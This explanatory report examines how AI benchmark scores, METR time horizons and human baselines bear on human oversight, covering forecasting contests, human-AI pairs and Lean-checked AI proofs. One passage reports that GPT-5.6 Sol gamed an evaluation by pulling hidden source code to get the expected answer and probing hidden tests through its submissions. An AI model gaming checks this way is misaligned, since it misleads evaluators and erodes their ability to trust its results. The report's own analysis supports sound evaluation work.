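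Near this ceiling, an agent's horizon depends heavily on its results on short tasks. When METR's analyst changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

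Other reasonable choices also lower the figure. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers Claude Opus 4.6's figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench problems, on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect the figure.

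The human times for the longest tasks are weak too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. METR's analyst compared estimates with later measurements and found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's true length, so a task rated at 16 hours might take people anywhere from 4 to 64 hours. The highest ratings are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to get a high rating if its length was overestimated. A rough correction for this noise reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the analyst stresses that its size is very uncertain.

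In June 2026 METR met a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it packed code into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
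|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The figures differ so much because the cheating affected several of the few long tasks that constrain the curve.

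In its next update, on 20 November 2026, METR extended the range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks raise the limit of what METR can measure, but finding, paying and timing enough people is hardest for these tasks.

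### Whose hours?

The people METR timed were new to each project, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed one error in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Across the issues tested, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a contractor 16 hours would take someone who knew the code about one to three. So few issues are weak evidence for the exact ratio, but the difference matters for oversight because the person who approves a change to a program is often its maintainer.

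The hours also come only from people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues counted 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which make up all the tasks longer than about a minute, and only 286 succeeded. If two people finish a task in four hours and a third gives up after eight, the task's length is four hours. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so most of METR's professionals might not have finished an "eight-hour task" at all.

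*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who contributed one task, questions the human times because people had an incentive to drop tasks they were making no progress on, and METR mostly cut them off at eight hours. METR agrees that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate the models' horizons. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the overrating of the longest tasks, and nobody has measured which is larger.

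METR defends its rule by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise a task needed, and others were interrupted or got bored. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early so they could move on to a task likely to earn them more.

The people tested have a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours when METR's own formula is applied to their successes and failures. On the same tasks, o3 was close to that level in April 2025, and GPT-5 passed it in August with 2.3 hours. GPT-5's result counts as a crossing under the definition used for other benchmarks, but METR does not treat it as one because it considers the 1.5 hours artificially low. METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task and would have expected a horizon of about eight hours.

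### Where the human curve meets the model's

Some analysts think METR should compare models with those human success rates anyway. METR holds agents to a 50% or 80% success rate at every task length, and people don't meet that standard on long tasks either. The analysts propose defining the horizon instead as the task length at which the model's success rate falls below that of the people METR timed.

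The table shows what the fitted curves imply for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite. The third column replaces the measured human curve with a hypothetical one for more skilled or better-motivated people, half of whom would succeed on a 16-hour task.

| Task length | People as METR timed them | Hypothetical stronger people | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 82% | 86% | 85% |
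| 1 hour | 57% | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 63% | 39% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 16% | 33% |

On tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, GPT-5 is ahead of the people METR timed, but it falls behind them on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead at every length in the table. On a log-odds scale, each curve becomes a straight line, and the lines for Claude Opus 4.5 and for people are so close to parallel that they meet only at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

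Against the stronger people, Claude Opus 4.5's lead ends at 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max keeps its lead slightly longer, up to 39 minutes, even though its 50% horizon is much shorter. Neither model has changed, but when two lines are nearly parallel, a small change in the slope of one moves the point where they cross a long way.

The analysts who made this calculation do not take the 444 billion minutes literally. They conclude that METR's series understates how fast models are catching up with people, and that human-level AI is not necessarily years away just because an 80% horizon of months is. On their measure, the models' horizon had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with about every seven months on METR's over the same period. They projected that models would overtake the timed people at every task length during 2026, and stronger performers soon afterwards.

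METR concludes that its human success rates reflect its pay scheme more than people's ability, and that human time is best used to compare models with each other. It has more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

METR has the better argument about the data. The human success rate of 22% at 16 hours is an extrapolation, since METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, and the 50% figure is an assumption. Neither is based on measurements of people working on 16-hour tasks. But the analysts are right that a horizon at a fixed success rate does not compare models with people, though readers often take it that way. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks, and nobody knows how many of them a good engineer would fail. Both sides want better human baselines,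 but these would be expensive, since METR's existing ones took 2,529 hours of work.

METR has since proposed its own crossing point, measured in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. Agents are cheaper than people only below that budget. METR's first test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%.

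The people in that comparison were active contributors to a project they had chosen to join, so they were more like the hypothetical stronger people than like contractors who move on when a task pays badly. But the $2,500 figure is based on interviews with two contributors and on one AI model's estimates of the work involved, and METR calls it very uncertain.

### The same ceiling in cybersecurity

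The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons in cybersecurity at an 80% success rate, on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a system. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

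The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024. The two organisations used different tasks in related fields, so this agreement makes it less likely that either result is an accident of task selection.

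However, both organisations' trends would be too steep if experts systematically overestimate how long the hardest tasks take. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few measured human times for those six.

AISI kept its measurements within range by limiting each agent to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit on any task, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Its figures are therefore comparable over time but understate what an agent with a larger budget can do. Under the limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon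 of 16 minutes.

### Three minutes without written reasoning

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a second model can read it. In 2026 researchers estimated how long a task models can handle when they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. They used several dozen benchmarks, including chess puzzles, sudoku, competition mathematics and tests of spotting sabotage by another AI, and rated each question by how long it takes people. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes of human working time, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to an hour.

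This figure matters for oversight because it suggests how much thinking a model can do without writing any of it down. A model that can manage only three minutes' worth has to write down its plan for any long task, and a reviewer can then read it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that monitoring this reasoning was therefore likely to work.

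GPT-6 Astra appears to have changed the figure considerably. It scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to fit the curve. The first estimate was two and a half hours, with no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two hours or more and assumed the model would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their best guess is between 15 and 40 minutes.

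That guess depends heavily on the number of imaginary benchmarks assumed. With one instead of ten, the estimate rises to more than an hour. Results also varied widely by subject, from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to over two hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it was pursuing a hidden goal. The safest conclusion is that GPT-6 Astra can do noticeably more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5 could. These times are not comparable with METR's, because the questions are mostly puzzles and exam problems that don't require building anything.

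### Work that a program can mark

In METR's original suite, a program checks whether the result of each task is right. Agents have advanced furthest on work of this kind. METR's progress report describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify. For example, they can recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and anyone can check the result by running both versions and comparing what they do. The same agents were much weaker on tasks that called for strategic judgement.

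The November update is consistent with this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can mark either kind of work, so METR needed people to judge the results, and developers find it harder to train models on such tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's internal systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

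In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for such a slowdown by scoring their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or little room for error. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the others. Even the messiest tasks were marked automatically, though, and the other source has only four months of data from one company. Both sources suggest that an agent's horizon on everyday work is shorter than its published one, but they differ on whether it is growing as fast.

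Horizons also vary by field. METR's note on limitations reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen than for software tasks, partly because models processed images poorly. A horizon measured on code is therefore weak evidence of how long an agent could be left to work on a spreadsheet.

### Hours of work and hours of review

A time horizon does help an overseer estimate the size of the work that agents can plausibly deliver. In early 2023 a model might complete a few minutes' worth of programming, and its user could read the result line by line. By 2026 agents were submitting work that would have taken a contractor one or two days. They usually produce it several times faster than a person would, so the reviewer also gets it sooner.

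The horizon is also a rough guide to how often work of a given length is wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything is wrong half the time at the 50% horizon and one time in five at the 80% horizon. These are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help the reviewer only on the tasks with mixed results.

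The horizon doesn't measure how long a reviewer needs or whether the reviewer would notice a mistake. No one in METR's timed sessions had to check an agent's work. Whether longer work is harder to check probably depends on the kind of work. A person can test whether a program runs faster in seconds, even if it took two days to write, but a two-day analysis with one wrong assumption near the start might take another two days to check.

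When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the automatic marking accepted solutions that the model had obtained by cheating. METR searches for such cases by hand and with language models and keywords, and several people then check every suspicious attempt. The model's horizon was 11 hours after that review and more than 270 hours without it.

Even when agents behave well, the human effort they save may not grow as fast as their time horizon. METR points out in its note on limitations that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and fixing it themselves. A benchmark that ends when the agent submits its answer cannot supply those figures, so METR suggests using screen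 recordings or the logs of coding tools.

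## What changes when people are measured again, or given AI to work with?

Most charts show the human score as a flat line because people were tested only once. That line is an unreliable basis for judging oversight, because people's ability can change and overseers may work with AI. The forecasting website Metaculus tests professionals again each season. Their lead over AI rose from about 11 points per question in 2024 to 20 in mid-2025, then fell to 0.26 in summer 2026, and they could use AI themselves. In other kinds of work, AI has helped beginners far more than experts, and people working with a model have often done worse than the model alone.

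### One measurement used for years

A fixed human score is useful for comparing models with each other because it gives them all the same reference point. It is less useful for oversight, because someone checking a model's work in 2026 has newer tools than the people who took GPQA in 2023 and has spent three years either practising their skills or relying on AI.

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people. The best AI systems are now probably as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). But the superforecasters' adjusted score dates from July 2024, as *The Copier Line* points out. Even so, their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, because the organisers rescale all scores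 against a reference value that had risen.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the outcome. It expects a new round with superforecasters in the autumn but doubts that this will settle the question, because AI forecasters can anchor their answers to market prices. *The Copier Line* supports part of this objection. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price available to them, and none demonstrably beat it.

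### How Metaculus scores people and bots

Metaculus asks both sides new questions about real events. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Nobody knew the answers when the forecasts closed, so no model could have memorised them.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* sets out the scoring. If the bots gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professionals gave it probability *p*, the bots' score on that question is

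100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

A negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 73% to an event that happened and the bots gave 60%, the professionals lead by about 20 points on that question. An average lead of 20 means they typically gave the true outcome 22% more probability than the bots. An average lead of 0.26 is like giving the true outcome 50.13% instead of 50%.

Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When the bots forecast 99% and the professionals 90%, the bots gain about 10 points if the event happens and lose 230 if it doesn't. A team can therefore score better on most questions and still only tie overall. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better score on 64% of questions but led by only 1.25 points on average, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

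Metaculus chooses ten professionals for their past accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The bot team is made up of the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The conditions favour the professionals. In spring 2026 they had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus also bars people from helping the bots during the tournament.

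### From 20 points to 0.26

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series, shown here as the professionals' lead. The last interval is an estimate from the published p-value.

| Season | Bots in the team | Question types | Professionals' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 9 | Yes-or-no | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October to December 2024 | 1 | Yes-or-no | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
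| January to March 2025 | 10 | Three types | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April to June 2025 | 10 | Three types | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | Three types | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | Three types | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The early seasons are hard to compare. In the first, described in Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, nine bots faced the professionals on 113 questions. In the second, the bot "team" was a single bot. In the third, Wilson and Bash added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which bots were bad at. In mid-2025, the professionals led by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions, not much more than their 11.3-point lead in the first season, and by 32.9 points on multiple-choice questions.

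The fall in 2026 is far too large for the question mix to explain, since the mix changed little. The bots improved on all three types of question and were ahead on numerical ones in spring, though there were few questions of each type. The individual rankings changed more slowly. All ten professionals beat every bot in mid-2025, nine did in spring 2026, and four did that summer.

The difference between 1.25 and 0.26 is not meaningful by itself. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could in truth have been 6 points better. But the two teams had also begun to agree. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the gap between them on a typical question fell from about 42 points in mid-2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, so an employer's choice between their forecasts would usually have mattered less.

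Better models explain only part of the bots' improvement. Metaculus runs simple bots that do one search and combine five answers to the same prompt. One of them, using OpenAI's o3, came second of 96 bots in mid-2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th of 173, behind bots with more elaborate research software. Adding more bots to the team did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

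Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that three AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, in September 2026. That is consistent with the summer result, but individual rankings in a single contest depend partly on luck.

### Could the professionals use AI?

Metaculus' analysis of the mid-2025 season suggests that the professional forecasters' lead may have grown partly because they had better AI tools for research. The professionals it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' own analyses, also states that the professionals use language models. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. Telling the Future's *Tetlock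 Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top forecasters in general use language models too.

The Metaculus line is therefore an AI-assisted baseline, although nobody has published how much each professional relied on AI. The baseline also seems to have risen for a time. Metaculus kept one GPT-4o bot in the tournament with few changes, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. Bots in general were evidently getting better, yet the professionals' lead did not shrink. The most likely explanation is that the professionals were improving too. A chart with a flat human line would hide that possibility, though the evidence for it is weak because ranks depend on who enters and the intervals for the first four seasons overlap.

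Parity is also harder to interpret when the professionals can use AI. They may have consulted models, with human judgement adding little on these questions that the bots lacked. Or they may have hardly used AI and reached the same accuracy as the bots independently. The growing agreement between the teams fits either explanation. Metaculus would need a third team of professionals working without AI to distinguish between them.

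### Non-experts with a model and with the internet

The web-assisted baseline was meant to represent a conscientious person looking things up. By 2026 such a person would probably also ask a model, which can make a large difference. AISI had people without a scientific background write biology laboratory protocols, some using frontier models and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

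Odds are successes divided by failures, so the change in the success rate depends on the starting rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply a 54% success rate for the AI group, or between 41% and 66% across the interval. If only 5% had succeeded, it would imply 20%. In either case, the score of people with a search engine would be far below what the same people could achieve with AI.

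GPQA's web-assisted score of 34% has the same weakness. A non-expert who copied a leading model's answers in 2026 would get more than 90% on the Diamond questions without understanding any of them. The web-assisted score therefore understates what people can now produce, while a score achieved with AI can greatly overstate how well they can check answers. AISI compared two groups of people, so its result leaves open whether the non-experts contributed anything to the protocols beyond what the model would have written.

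AI assistance also changes the gap between beginners and experts. Margondai and colleagues collect several experiments on this. Novice customer-support agents became at least 30% more productive. Among 4,867 software developers, those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and junior developers gained the most. But in a 2025 trial by METR, 16 highly experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they were allowed AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, which have since changed a great deal. Still, if beginners generally gain more, the gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller with AI, and the gap measured without it would overstate how much an expert adds when both have a model.

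### When do pairs beat the better partner?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, covers 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The last column converts *g* into where an average human-AI pair would rank among the scores it is compared with, assuming normally distributed scores.

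| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | Place of the average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 74th percentile |
| Pair against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | 41st percentile |
| Pair against the better partner, where that was the person | +0.46 | 68th percentile |
| Pair against the better partner, where that was the AI | −0.54 | 29th percentile |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two only where the person was better alone. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse. This complicates keeping people in charge once AI outperforms them.

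This may be because reviewers have to be more selective about overruling a model as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. That lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, which the reviewer can recover by fixing 7.5% of the wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, overruling 5% of its correct answers lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, and the reviewer has to fix 45% of the wrong answers to break even.

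The meta-analysis is a poor guide to the size of the effect with current models. Most of its experiments predate frontier language models and used simple systems that sort cases into categories. The results also vary widely, and differences between the experiments, rather than chance, account for 97.7% of that variation, so the average is little help in predicting the effect for any particular pairing of human and AI.

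One study with a frontier model of its day fits the pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024), whose results Margondai and colleagues report, scored physicians on diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians gained little from access to it.

Later studies tend to leave out one of the three scores: people alone, AI alone, or people using AI. METR's trial compared experienced developers with and without AI, but did not test the AI alone on the same work. A 2025 study by researchers affiliated with Microsoft compared 21 physicians with an AI system on 304 difficult published cases. The system scored at least 80%, while the physicians scored 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to search the web or ask colleagues, so their score does not reflect normal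 medical practice.

*CentaurEval* (2025) covers all three conditions with programming tasks designed to be too hard for current models alone, tediously slow for people alone, and solvable by the two together. Its developers add requirements that a model cannot easily work out and components that are tedious to write by hand, and they accept a task only after checking it against criteria like these. Participants rated the tasks as realistic.

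This is a good way to find out how people and models divide up work, but not whether pairs generally do better, because the makers chose tasks on which each partner alone would struggle. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar bias because its organisers kept the questions that models had failed. A better model could also remove the pair's advantage, since the tasks only had to be too hard for the models available at the time.

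### Scoring the pair

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that evaluators should routinely use "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Their main concern is economic. They argue that if developers compete on tests that models take alone, they will build systems that replace people, and that testing the pair would reward systems that help people.

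The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a page explaining the proposal, specifies what such a test needs: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. It writes the performance *Y* of a pair using model *i* as

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. An ordinary benchmark score is *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0), the model without a person. A traditional human baseline is *f*ᵢ(0, *L*), the person without a model. The pair's own score is *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*), which most charts omit.

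In Goh and colleagues' results, for example, physicians scored 74 alone and 76 with the AI, while the AI scored 92 alone. The AI therefore added 2 points to the physicians' score, and the physicians took 16 points off the AI's. The second difference matters more for oversight because it shows whether involving a person improved the outcome. The formula also gives a reason to measure how much the score rises with each extra minute of human time. If the increase is close to zero, giving reviewers more time will not help, and an organisation would do better to train them or find different ones.

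The proposal has practical problems, some of which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges. Human studies are slow, expensive and harder to reproduce than automatic tests, and many machine-learning teams have little experience with them. Simulated people would be cheaper, but nobody yet trusts them to behave like real ones. The lab suggests recruiting online workers, running trials inside existing products, and holding public competitions. Existing benchmarks could also be opened to human-AI pairs, which would cost less than designing new ones. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

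Cost matters more here than for an ordinary baseline because the result goes out of date sooner. A score for unaided chemists can be used for years, if imperfectly, but a score for chemists using one model applies to that model, which developers may replace before the study is finished. The second score also depends on how skilled the participants are at using AI, which varies between people and changes with practice.

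A more basic objection is that a pair's score can rise while the person does less. If a new model is right 95% of the time and its user approves everything, the pair scores 95%, which would look like excellent collaboration. Readers can tell that the person added nothing only if they also see the model's score alone. Centaur evaluations are therefore useful for studying oversight only if evaluators publish scores for the person, the model and the pair. They are also the wrong test for an agent that will run unattended.

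### Can the human line fall?

People who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. If that happens with AI, the unaided baseline from 2023 will overstate how well overseers in 2026 perform without AI, and the true gap between human and model scores will be wider than the charts show.

The most discussed evidence is from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at several centres before and after AI assistance became routine. Margondai and colleagues report that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures done without AI beforehand and 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

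Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate, which depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how many of those cases the doctor catches. If the doctors always caught 80% of cases, a fall in the share of patients with adenomas from 35.5% to 28% would produce the reported figures with no loss of skill. If the share had stayed at 35.5%, the doctors would have gone from catching 80% of cases to 63%. These explanations are hard to tell apart in an observational study.

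The critics also pointed out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and a hurried examination finds less. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although a study of 19 doctors could miss a moderate decline. An earlier randomised trial had found that AI of this kind did not improve detection, and if that is right, the AI gave doctors less help that they could come to depend on.

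Evidence from older technology is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots who, after years of automation, could still handle the controls but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a supervisor needs. But two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. That result may not apply to language models, because calculators took over only the arithmetic, while a language model can also take over the reasoning.

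The colonoscopy study is a reason to test whether doctors' unaided performance falls after they work with AI, but it is not yet good evidence that it does. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided.

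## Can the score gap widen while the oversight gap does not?

The score gap can widen while the oversight gap does not, because people can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced. In October 2026, AI refuted a hypothesis about computation that had stood for about 25 years, and a program verified the proof step by step. A model can also become so accurate that fewer errors get past its reviewers, even though they catch a smaller share of them. But on a typical GPQA question, reviewers have little to go on except their own answer, and a high average score does not protect against errors that are rare and costly, or deliberate.

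### From scores to oversight

The argument that benchmark scores show oversight to be failing has three steps:

1. Models outscore experts by a growing margin.
2. Whoever scores lower cannot judge the work of whoever scores higher.
3. Therefore, human oversight of AI is failing.

Step 2 is hard to reject if reviewers can check an answer only by working out their own. Let *m* be the share of questions the model gets right, *e* the share the expert gets right, and *b* the share they both get right. The model alone is right on *m* − *b* of the questions, and the expert alone on *e* − *b*. The difference is *m* − *e*, whatever *b* is. So when exactly one of them is right, it is usually the expert before a crossing and the model after it.

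On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and OpenAI's PhDs scored 69.7%. The model missed 3.7% of the questions, so the PhDs could have been right where it was wrong on at most that share. If they were, the model was right where they were wrong on 30.3%. PhDs who insisted on their own answers would therefore have rejected at least eight correct answers for every error they fixed. Without other evidence, they would get the most answers right by always deferring to the model, but then they would correct none of its errors. They could still recheck the answers they disagreed with, but that helps only if they have another way to check them.

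### Checking a proof that nobody had found

For some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies them all. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible settings. If someone proposes a setting that works, anyone can confirm it by going down the list, but confirming that no setting works is much harder.

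Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with three leading researchers, reports that two of them proposed the hypothesis around 25 years ago and that hundreds of studies rely on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so on large enough problems the algorithm is faster than any algorithm that takes exp(*cn*) time, however small the positive constant *c*.

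If refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis were the only question on a benchmark, the models would have scored 100% and people 0%. People could still tell that the answer was right, because OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step against fixed logical rules. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI ran the Lean check the day after its model found the proof. Scientific American, in its report on another OpenAI result about the equations of fluid flow, wrote that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

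A person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one that matters. This is much less work than checking the proof, but it still matters. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean has not checked the paper's exact bound.

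People can also know that a proof is correct without understanding it. Earlier that month OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and this proof also came with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, then spent weeks studying the proof, using GPT-6 Astra and working with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Aaronson reports that the write-up was very hard to read and that at first almost nobody understood any of the proofs released that day. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses a similar AI proof, for a problem that Yuen, who wrote the piece, had partly solved in 2016. Yuen takes the proof to be correct because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need some time to digest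 it.

Lean closes most of the oversight gap for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it does less for someone deciding what to build on the theorem. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, told AFP that AI looks set to take over much of the solving and leave people to verify and explain the results, though perhaps only until next year.

The effort needed to check a result can vary enormously, even between two results from the same model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found using Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that anyone can verify this attack by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme for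 a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys.

The other attack was a faster way to break a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack is still far too slow to run, so somebody has to check the mathematics instead. The model took several days to develop it. Anthropic's researchers then spent several hundred hours validating it and preparing the paper, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic expects that verifying attacks may soon limit this kind of research more than discovering them does.

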